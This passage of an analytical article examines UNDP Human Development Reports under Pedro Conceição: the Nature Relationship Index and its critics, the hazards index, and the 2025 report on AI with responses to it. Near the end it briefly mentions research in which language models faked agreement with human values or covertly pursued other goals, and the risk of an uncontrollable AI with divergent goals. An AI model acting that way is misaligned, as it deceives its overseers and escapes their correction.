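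The team traced both the stall and the strain on nature to broken relationships among people and between people and nature. In a preview of the report, UNDP said that development depends on the quality of these relationships as well as on physical, human and natural capital. It is hard to test whether broken relationships caused a slowdown of 0.004 points a year. Conflict and food insecurity, which UNDP also cites, are more direct explanations. The report's most concrete contributions are two new indices.

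### The Nature Relationship Index

The Nature Relationship Index (NRI) began with a paper in the journal *Nature* in June 2025, *An aspirational approach to planetary futures*. Conceição was one of its 19 authors, along with the ecologists Erle Ellis and Yadvinder Malhi. According to the Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery (2026) at Oxford, they wanted to help countries find ways to improve people's lives while nature flourishes, rather than focus only on limiting damage. The historian Frankopan, another co-author, argues in *Measuring Our Relationship With Nature* that people who constantly hear that they are the problem become apathetic or anxious. The PHDI had taken the older approach of lowering a country's score for the harm it does.

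The developers modelled the new index on the HDI. UNDP's *Beyond fear and constraints* explains that nobody needs a long debate about whether a long and healthy life is good, and that life expectancy measures it with one number. The developers hoped to find equally intuitive indicators for nature. *联合国发布新指标用于衡量每个国家与自然的关系* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of a news story in *Science*, reports that they reviewed more than 200 candidates and consulted 390 experts in 54 countries. They settled on three dimensions with two indicators each.

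| Dimension | Indicator | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nature is accessible | Shared landscapes | Room that the countryside leaves for other species |
| | Accessible urban open space | Access to public space in cities |
| Nature is respected | Climate-friendly economy | Effect of the economy on the climate |
| | Biodiversity-friendly consumption | Extinction risk caused by what people consume |
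| Nature is safeguarded | Habitat conserved | Share of important habitats in protected areas |
| | Clean air and water | Pollution of air and water |

Each of the six indicators runs from 0 to 1 against a set benchmark, and the final score is an average, so a country would score 1 only if it met all six benchmarks. The data cover 194 countries and territories, but 42 lack at least one indicator, so only 152 have a score. Ellis (2026) reports in *Why the US ranks 17th in human development* that the world average is 0.59 and that Finland comes first with only 0.80. The United States is 17th on the HDI and 124th on the NRI.

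UNDP's *The Nature Relationship Index* reports an average score of 0.62 for countries with low human development and 0.61 for those with very high human development. The poorer group does better on shared landscapes and a climate-friendly economy, because more of its people live close to nature and its economies emit less. The richer group does better on urban open space and conserved habitat. These differences roughly cancel when the indicators are averaged.

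The groups in between score lower, at 0.57 for medium and 0.55 for high human development. This may be because countries damage nature as they industrialise and repair some of the damage once they are rich. Kuznets had proposed the same pattern for inequality, and Conceição simulated it in 2001. But the NRI covers a single point in time, and UNDP warns that it cannot show how countries reached their positions. Today's rich countries may instead have had different histories and climates.

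According to 李, Conceição told *Science* that countries such as Sweden and Estonia, which do well on both indices, show that development does not have to harm nature. Their scores show that a country can score high on both, but not whether the rest of the world could do the same. No country has come close to meeting all the benchmarks.

### Objections to the index

One of the researchers who developed the NRI has criticised how it treats protected areas. The United Kingdom ranks 20th, with a score of 0.69, although another measure puts it among the most nature-depleted countries. In the Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery's *UN has scored nations based on environmental stewardship* (2026), the researcher explains that almost 87 per cent of the country's key biodiversity areas lie within national parks or similar zones, which puts it 12th for conserved habitat. But the index records only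 whether an area is protected on paper, not its ecological condition. As little as 5 per cent of British land and sea may have high-quality protection, so the researcher considers the score almost certainly inflated.

Britain's average also hides weak results. The country ranks 139th for shared landscapes, 112th for a climate-friendly economy and 87th for clean air and water. 李 attributes its good overall position to decades of work on cleaner electricity, but its low rank on the climate indicator makes that unlikely. Unlike the HDI's geometric mean, an ordinary average does not penalise uneven results, so a long list of protected areas can make up for intensively farmed countryside.

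A related problem is that some of the poorest countries score high. SEJ's *Here's Where People and Nature Are Thriving Together* (2026), an extract from a *New York Times* report, lists Burkina Faso and the Central African Republic among the top scorers. Benin is second in the world with 0.786, partly because it has very little industry. Low emissions are good for the climate whatever their cause, but a country that emits little because its people cannot afford electricity has not found a better way to live with nature. If it grew richer in the usual way, its score would fall. The office answers that the NRI complements the HDI rather than replaces it. That works if people read the two numbers side by side, since a low HDI would reveal the poverty.

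According to 李, Ellis concedes that the first version ignores basic differences between countries. Desert countries are short of water whatever their governments do, and farming threatens more species in the tropics because more species live there. UNDP lists this problem and the one about the quality of protection among the index's limits. It advises readers not to make much of small differences between scores and does not claim that the NRI measures environmental sustainability as a whole.

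Given these admissions, the scores are less suitable for ranking countries than for finding each country's weak points. UNDP's main chart lists countries alphabetically within each HDI group, which plays down the competition. Newspapers have ranked the countries anyway. Amoussou's (2026) headline, *Le Bénin devance la France et les États-Unis dans l’Indice de relation*, puts Benin ahead of France and the United States. This kind of attention made the HDI influential, and 李 quotes the ecological economist Andrew Fanning as saying that UNDP's credibility could do the same for the NRI. The attention also makes the index's flaws matter more, since a government that wanted a quick improvement could declare a new park without changing anything inside it.

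### Hazards and what people believe about each other

The Planetary Hazards Index, which the office describes as a pilot, measures a place's combined exposure to six hazards: wildfires, floods, tropical cyclones, drought, very heavy rain, and extreme heat with humidity. UNDP found that places with a lower HDI tend to be more exposed. The same flood does more harm where houses are flimsy and hospitals are far away, so the gap in suffering between poor and rich places is probably wider than the gap in exposure.

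The team argues that concern about nature leads to so little action because people underestimate how much others care. UNDP's administrator, Alexander De Croo, said at the release that almost 70 per cent of people would work with others towards common climate goals, but that many don't believe other people would do the same. The 2023/24 team had made the same point, citing a survey by the economist Peter Andre and colleagues of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. In that survey, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, but on average people guessed that only 43 per cent of others would.

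Correcting this mistake requires only publishing the true figure. How much that would achieve depends on why people hold back. People who would contribute if others did might start once they learn that most are willing. The correction would not move those who prefer to let others pay, and it might even reassure them that the work will get done without them. Governments can be in that second position. In the earlier example of ten countries, each gained by dropping out even when it was certain the other nine would act. It is also easier to say that one is willing to give money than to give it. The finding is a good reason to make public support visible, and Conceição drew a similar lesson at the release when he called for empowering people instead of treating them as "a destructive force to be constrained".

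## The 2025 report on artificial intelligence and his statements on AI

The report on artificial intelligence came out on 6 May 2025, between the report on polarization and the one on nature. Conceição described the three as a trilogy in *Who gains from AI?*, an interview with the political scientist Dan Banik on the podcast *In Pursuit of Development*. Each addresses one source of the uncertainty that the 2021/22 report examined.

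UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025) begins with the HDI, which was barely rising. Apart from the pandemic years, the increase projected for 2024 was the smallest since records began in 1990, and less than a quarter of the usual yearly gain. The gap between the top and bottom of the index had widened for four years. According to SweDev's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), Achim Steiner, then UNDP's administrator, said such slow progress could become "the new normal". The 2026 report found that progress had not recovered.

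Many poor countries had developed by moving workers into export factories. The team saw that route narrowing because of automation, trade tensions and a shortage of outside finance, and hoped that AI could open others. A small firm can find facts on the web only if it knows what to look for. A chatbot can answer a vague question and suggest what to ask next, so it comes closer to providing the know-how that such firms lack. But people without electricity or an internet connection would fall further behind, and only 6 per cent of young people in sub-Saharan Africa meet a global standard for basic skills in maths and science.

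### How AI differs from earlier software

The report describes the history of computing as a series of machines, each able to do a wider range of tasks with less human effort per task. The idea comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, who sat on the report's advisory board, and Sayash Kapoor. The tabulating machine used in the 1890 US census did only one job, but it cut the processing time from eight years to two, although the population had grown by a quarter. The clerks stayed because people still had to write the reports and now also punch the cards.

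Later, programmable computers could do any task that a programmer could spell out step by step. Nobody can spell out how to recognise every chair, so a machine-learning system learns to do so from many labelled pictures. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, learns from huge collections of text, images and sound, and its users need only describe what they want in ordinary language.

Economists used to expect machines to take over routine tasks, whose steps someone could specify in advance. According to UNDP, AI can also do things that people do tacitly, without following explicit rules. But it is less dependable than a conventional program, which gives the same output for the same input. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question or invent a fact.

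The team therefore also asks how much is at stake and how widely the consequences of a small difference in output can vary. Machines can take over tasks where both are low, but a person should check the result where both are high. One task that needs this check is searching social media for signs of suicidal intent, because the systems the team considered could not tell jokes about suicide from genuine distress.

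In 1999, Conceição and Heitor had used the same distinction to separate skills from ideas. If a machine can learn part of a skill from examples, that part becomes easy to copy, like an idea, and the contrast between skills and ideas weakens. One study in the 2025 report gives some support for this. An AI assistant helped the newest call-centre workers most and the most experienced ones hardly at all. The distinction is common in labour economics, though, so its use in 2025 isn't evidence that it came from Conceição.

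### Why capability does not settle the outcome

The team rejects forecasts that assume machines will be used for everything they can do. Its main example is radiology. One forecast in 2016 was that AI would make radiologists disappear within a decade. Demand for them grew instead, and there is now a global shortage. The team gives three reasons: reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks, someone has to interpret the software's suggestions, and faster reading frees time for other work. It also cites an estimate that advances in computer vision exposed 36 per cent of private-sector jobs in the United States to automation, but that automation made economic sense for only 8 per cent.

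These examples show that capability alone does not decide what happens to a job. They are less convincing as reassurance, because the 8 per cent would rise as AI became cheaper.

The team also wrote that AI cannot frame problems. Johannes Jaeger, a researcher at the University of Vienna, went further in a signed contribution, claiming that humans are creative in a way that algorithms can never be. The team's own example of chess counts against a claim that broad, because programs that taught themselves the game have played moves that no person was known to have made, and these inspired top players to improve. The team thinks AI can help with novelty and surprise, but that only people can decide whether the result has value.

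In medicine, the team pointed out that passing an exam is very different from treating a patient. It cited evidence that language models gave confident answers to multiple-choice medical questions even when every option was wrong. But it cited a study in which endoscopists working with AI made better diagnoses than endoscopists or AI did alone.

The team also named invented facts as a limit of AI, giving a rate of 37 per cent for OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, down from 60 per cent for its predecessor. Because the rate was changing so fast, the figure is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

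The team argued that AI cannot replace people in many roles because it cannot be held accountable for its decisions. This argument depends less on the state of the technology, because law and custom determine who is held accountable, however capable AI becomes.

### Agency, exclusion and power

In the human development approach, agency means people's ability to have their own goals and act on them. A machine-learning system makes decisions, even if only about spelling, and the team asks whether handing over a particular decision leaves people with more freedom or less. A weather forecast does a calculation that few farmers would want to do themselves and helps them plan their crops. A weapon that decides by itself who is a combatant leaves people with less freedom, because they are not free to carry a backpack if they don't know whether it will make them a target.

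UNDP recommends using simple, predictable tools where they are good enough and giving people time to check a decision before it takes effect. It also suggests that dull, repetitive decisions may be the best ones to automate.

Most uses of AI are less clearly beneficial than a weather forecast and less clearly harmful than a weapon. A recommendation algorithm saves people from sorting through everything online, but it also affects what they find out about, and the company behind it may have designed it to sell advertising. People rarely know what it has left out, so they can't easily judge whether it has increased their agency.

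The team argues that hype makes exclusion worse, because it leads people to treat a technology as a complete solution. For example, Google's Relate app learns to recognise the speech of people whom strangers find hard to understand. It could help many of them, but they need a suitable smartphone, a reliable connection and English, and the app has trouble with non-American expressions. In a related bias, ChatGPT's answers to questions about values are closest to those of people in very high HDI countries and furthest from those of people in low HDI countries.

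The chapter on power covers the companies that make these systems. Building a leading model takes computing power, skilled people and data. Nvidia dominates the market for advanced AI chips, and ASML effectively controls the equipment for making them. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022. Most users can only accept a company's terms or stay off its platform. The team doubts that most poorer countries could afford to compete to build the largest models. It sees more promise in international cooperation on some matters, such as evaluating models, and in the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024.

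### Three recommendations

The first recommendation is to build a "complementarity economy", in which AI helps workers instead of competing with them. Governments would encourage this through taxes, training and talks between employers and unions. The team wants governments to avoid what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls "so-so AI", which replaces people in tasks they already do well, destroying jobs without raising productivity. The call-centre assistant, by contrast, made new workers more productive without taking over their jobs.

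The second is to build human agency into AI from design to use. Developers now compete on benchmarks, many of which compare machines with people, and the team wants others that measure what a system does for human development. It favours projects such as AymurAI, a prototype for criminal courts in Argentina and Mexico. Court officials would work with the software to produce anonymised data on gender-based violence for researchers to study.

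The third is to remake education and health systems so that people can benefit from AI. Schools would focus more on critical and creative thinking and less on adding years of schooling, and clinics would use AI to support scarce staff. The team cites evidence from Sierra Leone that AI could help teachers at 90 per cent lower cost than conventional web searches.

A reviewer at Coyote Communications (2025), who had read the whole report, wanted more examples of what would work, especially in poor countries, and of what had already caused problems. The complaint is reasonable, particularly about the recommendations. The overview sets out a direction for governments but gives no costs or deadlines, which a finance minister would need when choosing between an AI tutor and another teacher.

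### The survey

The team also pooled results from a survey of people in 21 countries. The chart notes give the wording of the questions but not the number of respondents or the dates.

The share of respondents who reported interacting with AI in the past 30 days averaged about 20 per cent across learning apps, health services and work tools. About two-thirds of respondents in low, medium and high HDI countries expected to use an AI tool for education, medical advice or work over the next 12 months, compared with 46 per cent in very high HDI countries.

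The 20 per cent figure understates how many people used AI for any purpose, since UNDP elsewhere counts 41 per cent of men and 37 per cent of women in the survey as users. The expected increase is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from comparing what people remembered doing in one month with what they thought they might do in the next twelve.

Sixty-one per cent of respondents expected AI to augment their work, and 51 per cent expected it to automate some of it. Nearly four in ten expected both, so only about one in eight expected automation alone. These answers show that people were fairly hopeful, not what will happen to jobs. People who used AI more were more confident that it would make them productive, though confident people may be quicker to try it.

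The survey also asked people how much control they had over their lives, on a ten-point scale. In very high HDI countries, 45 per cent gave a score of eight or more, but only 32 per cent expected to do so in five years, as AI became part of daily life. The figures hardly changed in the other countries. The team suggests that greater exposure to AI may explain the difference. Age may also matter, since older respondents expected to lose more control than younger ones, and rich countries tend to have older populations.

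### What Conceição says himself

Conceição's own impressions appear most clearly in the report's acknowledgements, which he signed. He wrote that AI was in many ways like earlier technologies, but at times felt different because it could imitate distinctively human features. He also described the report as capturing a particular moment, when much was still uncertain.

Conceição was optimistic about AI on the day of the report's launch. Global Issues' *‘Alarming’ slowdown in human development* (2025) quotes him as saying that, with the right policies, AI could be a bridge to knowledge and skills for everyone "from farmers to small business owners". In *A matter of choice*, a joint session at the re:publica conference, he and Mutiso argued against both hype and fear.

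He was more political in *Human Development in the Age of AI*, a conversation with the United Nations University, where he said that "we must not cede agency to governments or tech leaders". The danger he described comes from powerful people, not from AI itself. He also observed that tools such as ChatGPT were spreading quickly in poorer countries, while the governance and training data behind them remained concentrated in rich ones.

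Banik asked him whether AI had become a runaway train. Conceição said his team was not worried about "losing control" in the way some people fear, and that the report explained why. He said that if something did run away, it would be because of choices people had made. He did not discuss human extinction or any other catastrophe in that interview, and UNU's written account of its conversation with him does not mention loss of control or catastrophic risk.

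In the report, the team declines to predict whether a superintelligence could destroy civilisation and asks what choices would make AI work for people. Jaeger, whose contribution does not necessarily represent the office's opinion, argues that algorithms want nothing because they are not alive, so machines could conquer the world only if people had instructed them to.

Neither addresses the usual worry about loss of control, that people might build a system whose goals differ from their own and be unable to stop it. Such a system would not have to be alive or want anything in Jaeger's sense. The report cites research in which language models faked agreement with human values or covertly pursued other goals. Human choices would have led to such a disaster, as Conceição says, but it could still be irreversible.

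People can also make choices that leave all of them worse off, as in the earlier example of ten countries and their emissions. Companies or governments racing to build AI can be in the same position if each wants everyone to slow down but none dares to do so alone. Conceição spent years on this problem, and the 2025 report calls for cooperation where races make it difficult, but he did not mention the problem in his answer to Banik.

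He raised nearer-term risks with Banik. He thinks AI should inform decisions about life, liberty and justice but not make them by itself. He called the decline in young people's mental well-being a "genuinely ugly" trend and thought AI-driven platforms contributed to it, though he acknowledged that the causes are disputed. He wants poorer countries to produce AI as well as use it.

On the economy, Conceição agrees with Narayanan that AI is a "normal technology", which raises productivity only after organisations change how they work. This account of how firms adopt AI is plausible, but it offers less guidance about what the most capable systems might do.

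### Whose choice?

Within the UN system, UNU responded sympathetically to the report's emphasis on choice. It described AI as an amplifier of both innovation and bias, with the outcome depending on how people govern it. Juan Grigera, who studies technological change and development at King's College London, was more critical. King's Global Affairs (2026) summarises his article for the journal *Development and Change* in *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?*

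Grigera gives the team credit for rejecting the idea that technology remakes the world whatever anyone wants. But he objects to the word "we", because a worker dismissed by an algorithm, or a civilian in a war where AI picks the targets, had no part in the decision. In a language analysis of the report, he found that AI appears about ten times a page and is the grammatical subject of a sentence about twice a page, while the firms that design and finance it are mentioned only in passing, if at all.

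According to King's Global Affairs, the report cites figures showing that one company makes 92 per cent of the chips used to train AI and three providers hold 67 per cent of the cloud computing market. Grigera adds that fewer than 20 corporations have produced almost every notable model since 2014.

Some of this criticism is too harsh. The report has a chapter on power, names several of the dominant firms and acknowledges that few people have much direct say over AI. The word count is also hard to interpret, because any report about a technology will mention it often, and a sentence such as "AI helps new workers most" does not imply that AI acts alone. Still, AI breaking into "a dizzying gallop" is a strange opening for an overview that argues people are in charge.

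Grigera's criticism applies better to the recommendations. Changing tax incentives, adding benchmarks and improving schools would do little to make the chip or cloud markets less concentrated. Collective bargaining, which the team supports, would give some workers a say, but not the self-employed, who make up much of the workforce in poor countries.

He also questions whether augmentation is always good for workers. An architect who tests designs with AI may gain freedom, while a council officer who used to write replies to residents may end up approving machine-written text, which makes the job worse even if the replies improve. The survey cannot distinguish between these cases, because both count as augmentation.

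Grigera attributes the continuing demand for radiologists to limits on training places and to staff shortages. If he is right, the example still shows that AI did not replace radiologists, but it does not support the idea that AI creates work. He also argues that clinics in poor countries need scanners, maintenance and trained staff before AI can help them screen for cancer.

In *General Purpose, Specific Consequences*, Grigera accepts that employers use AI to tighten their control over workers but criticises the assumption that this makes resistance impossible. He worries that the 2025 report's hopeful talk of choice could direct public and development money to the same companies that leave everyone else with fewer options. Conceição's remark to UNU about tech leaders suggests that he shares some of this concern. As a remedy, he stressed there the need for international cooperation through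 initiatives such as the Global Digital Compact, which governments agreed to but which does not bind the companies.
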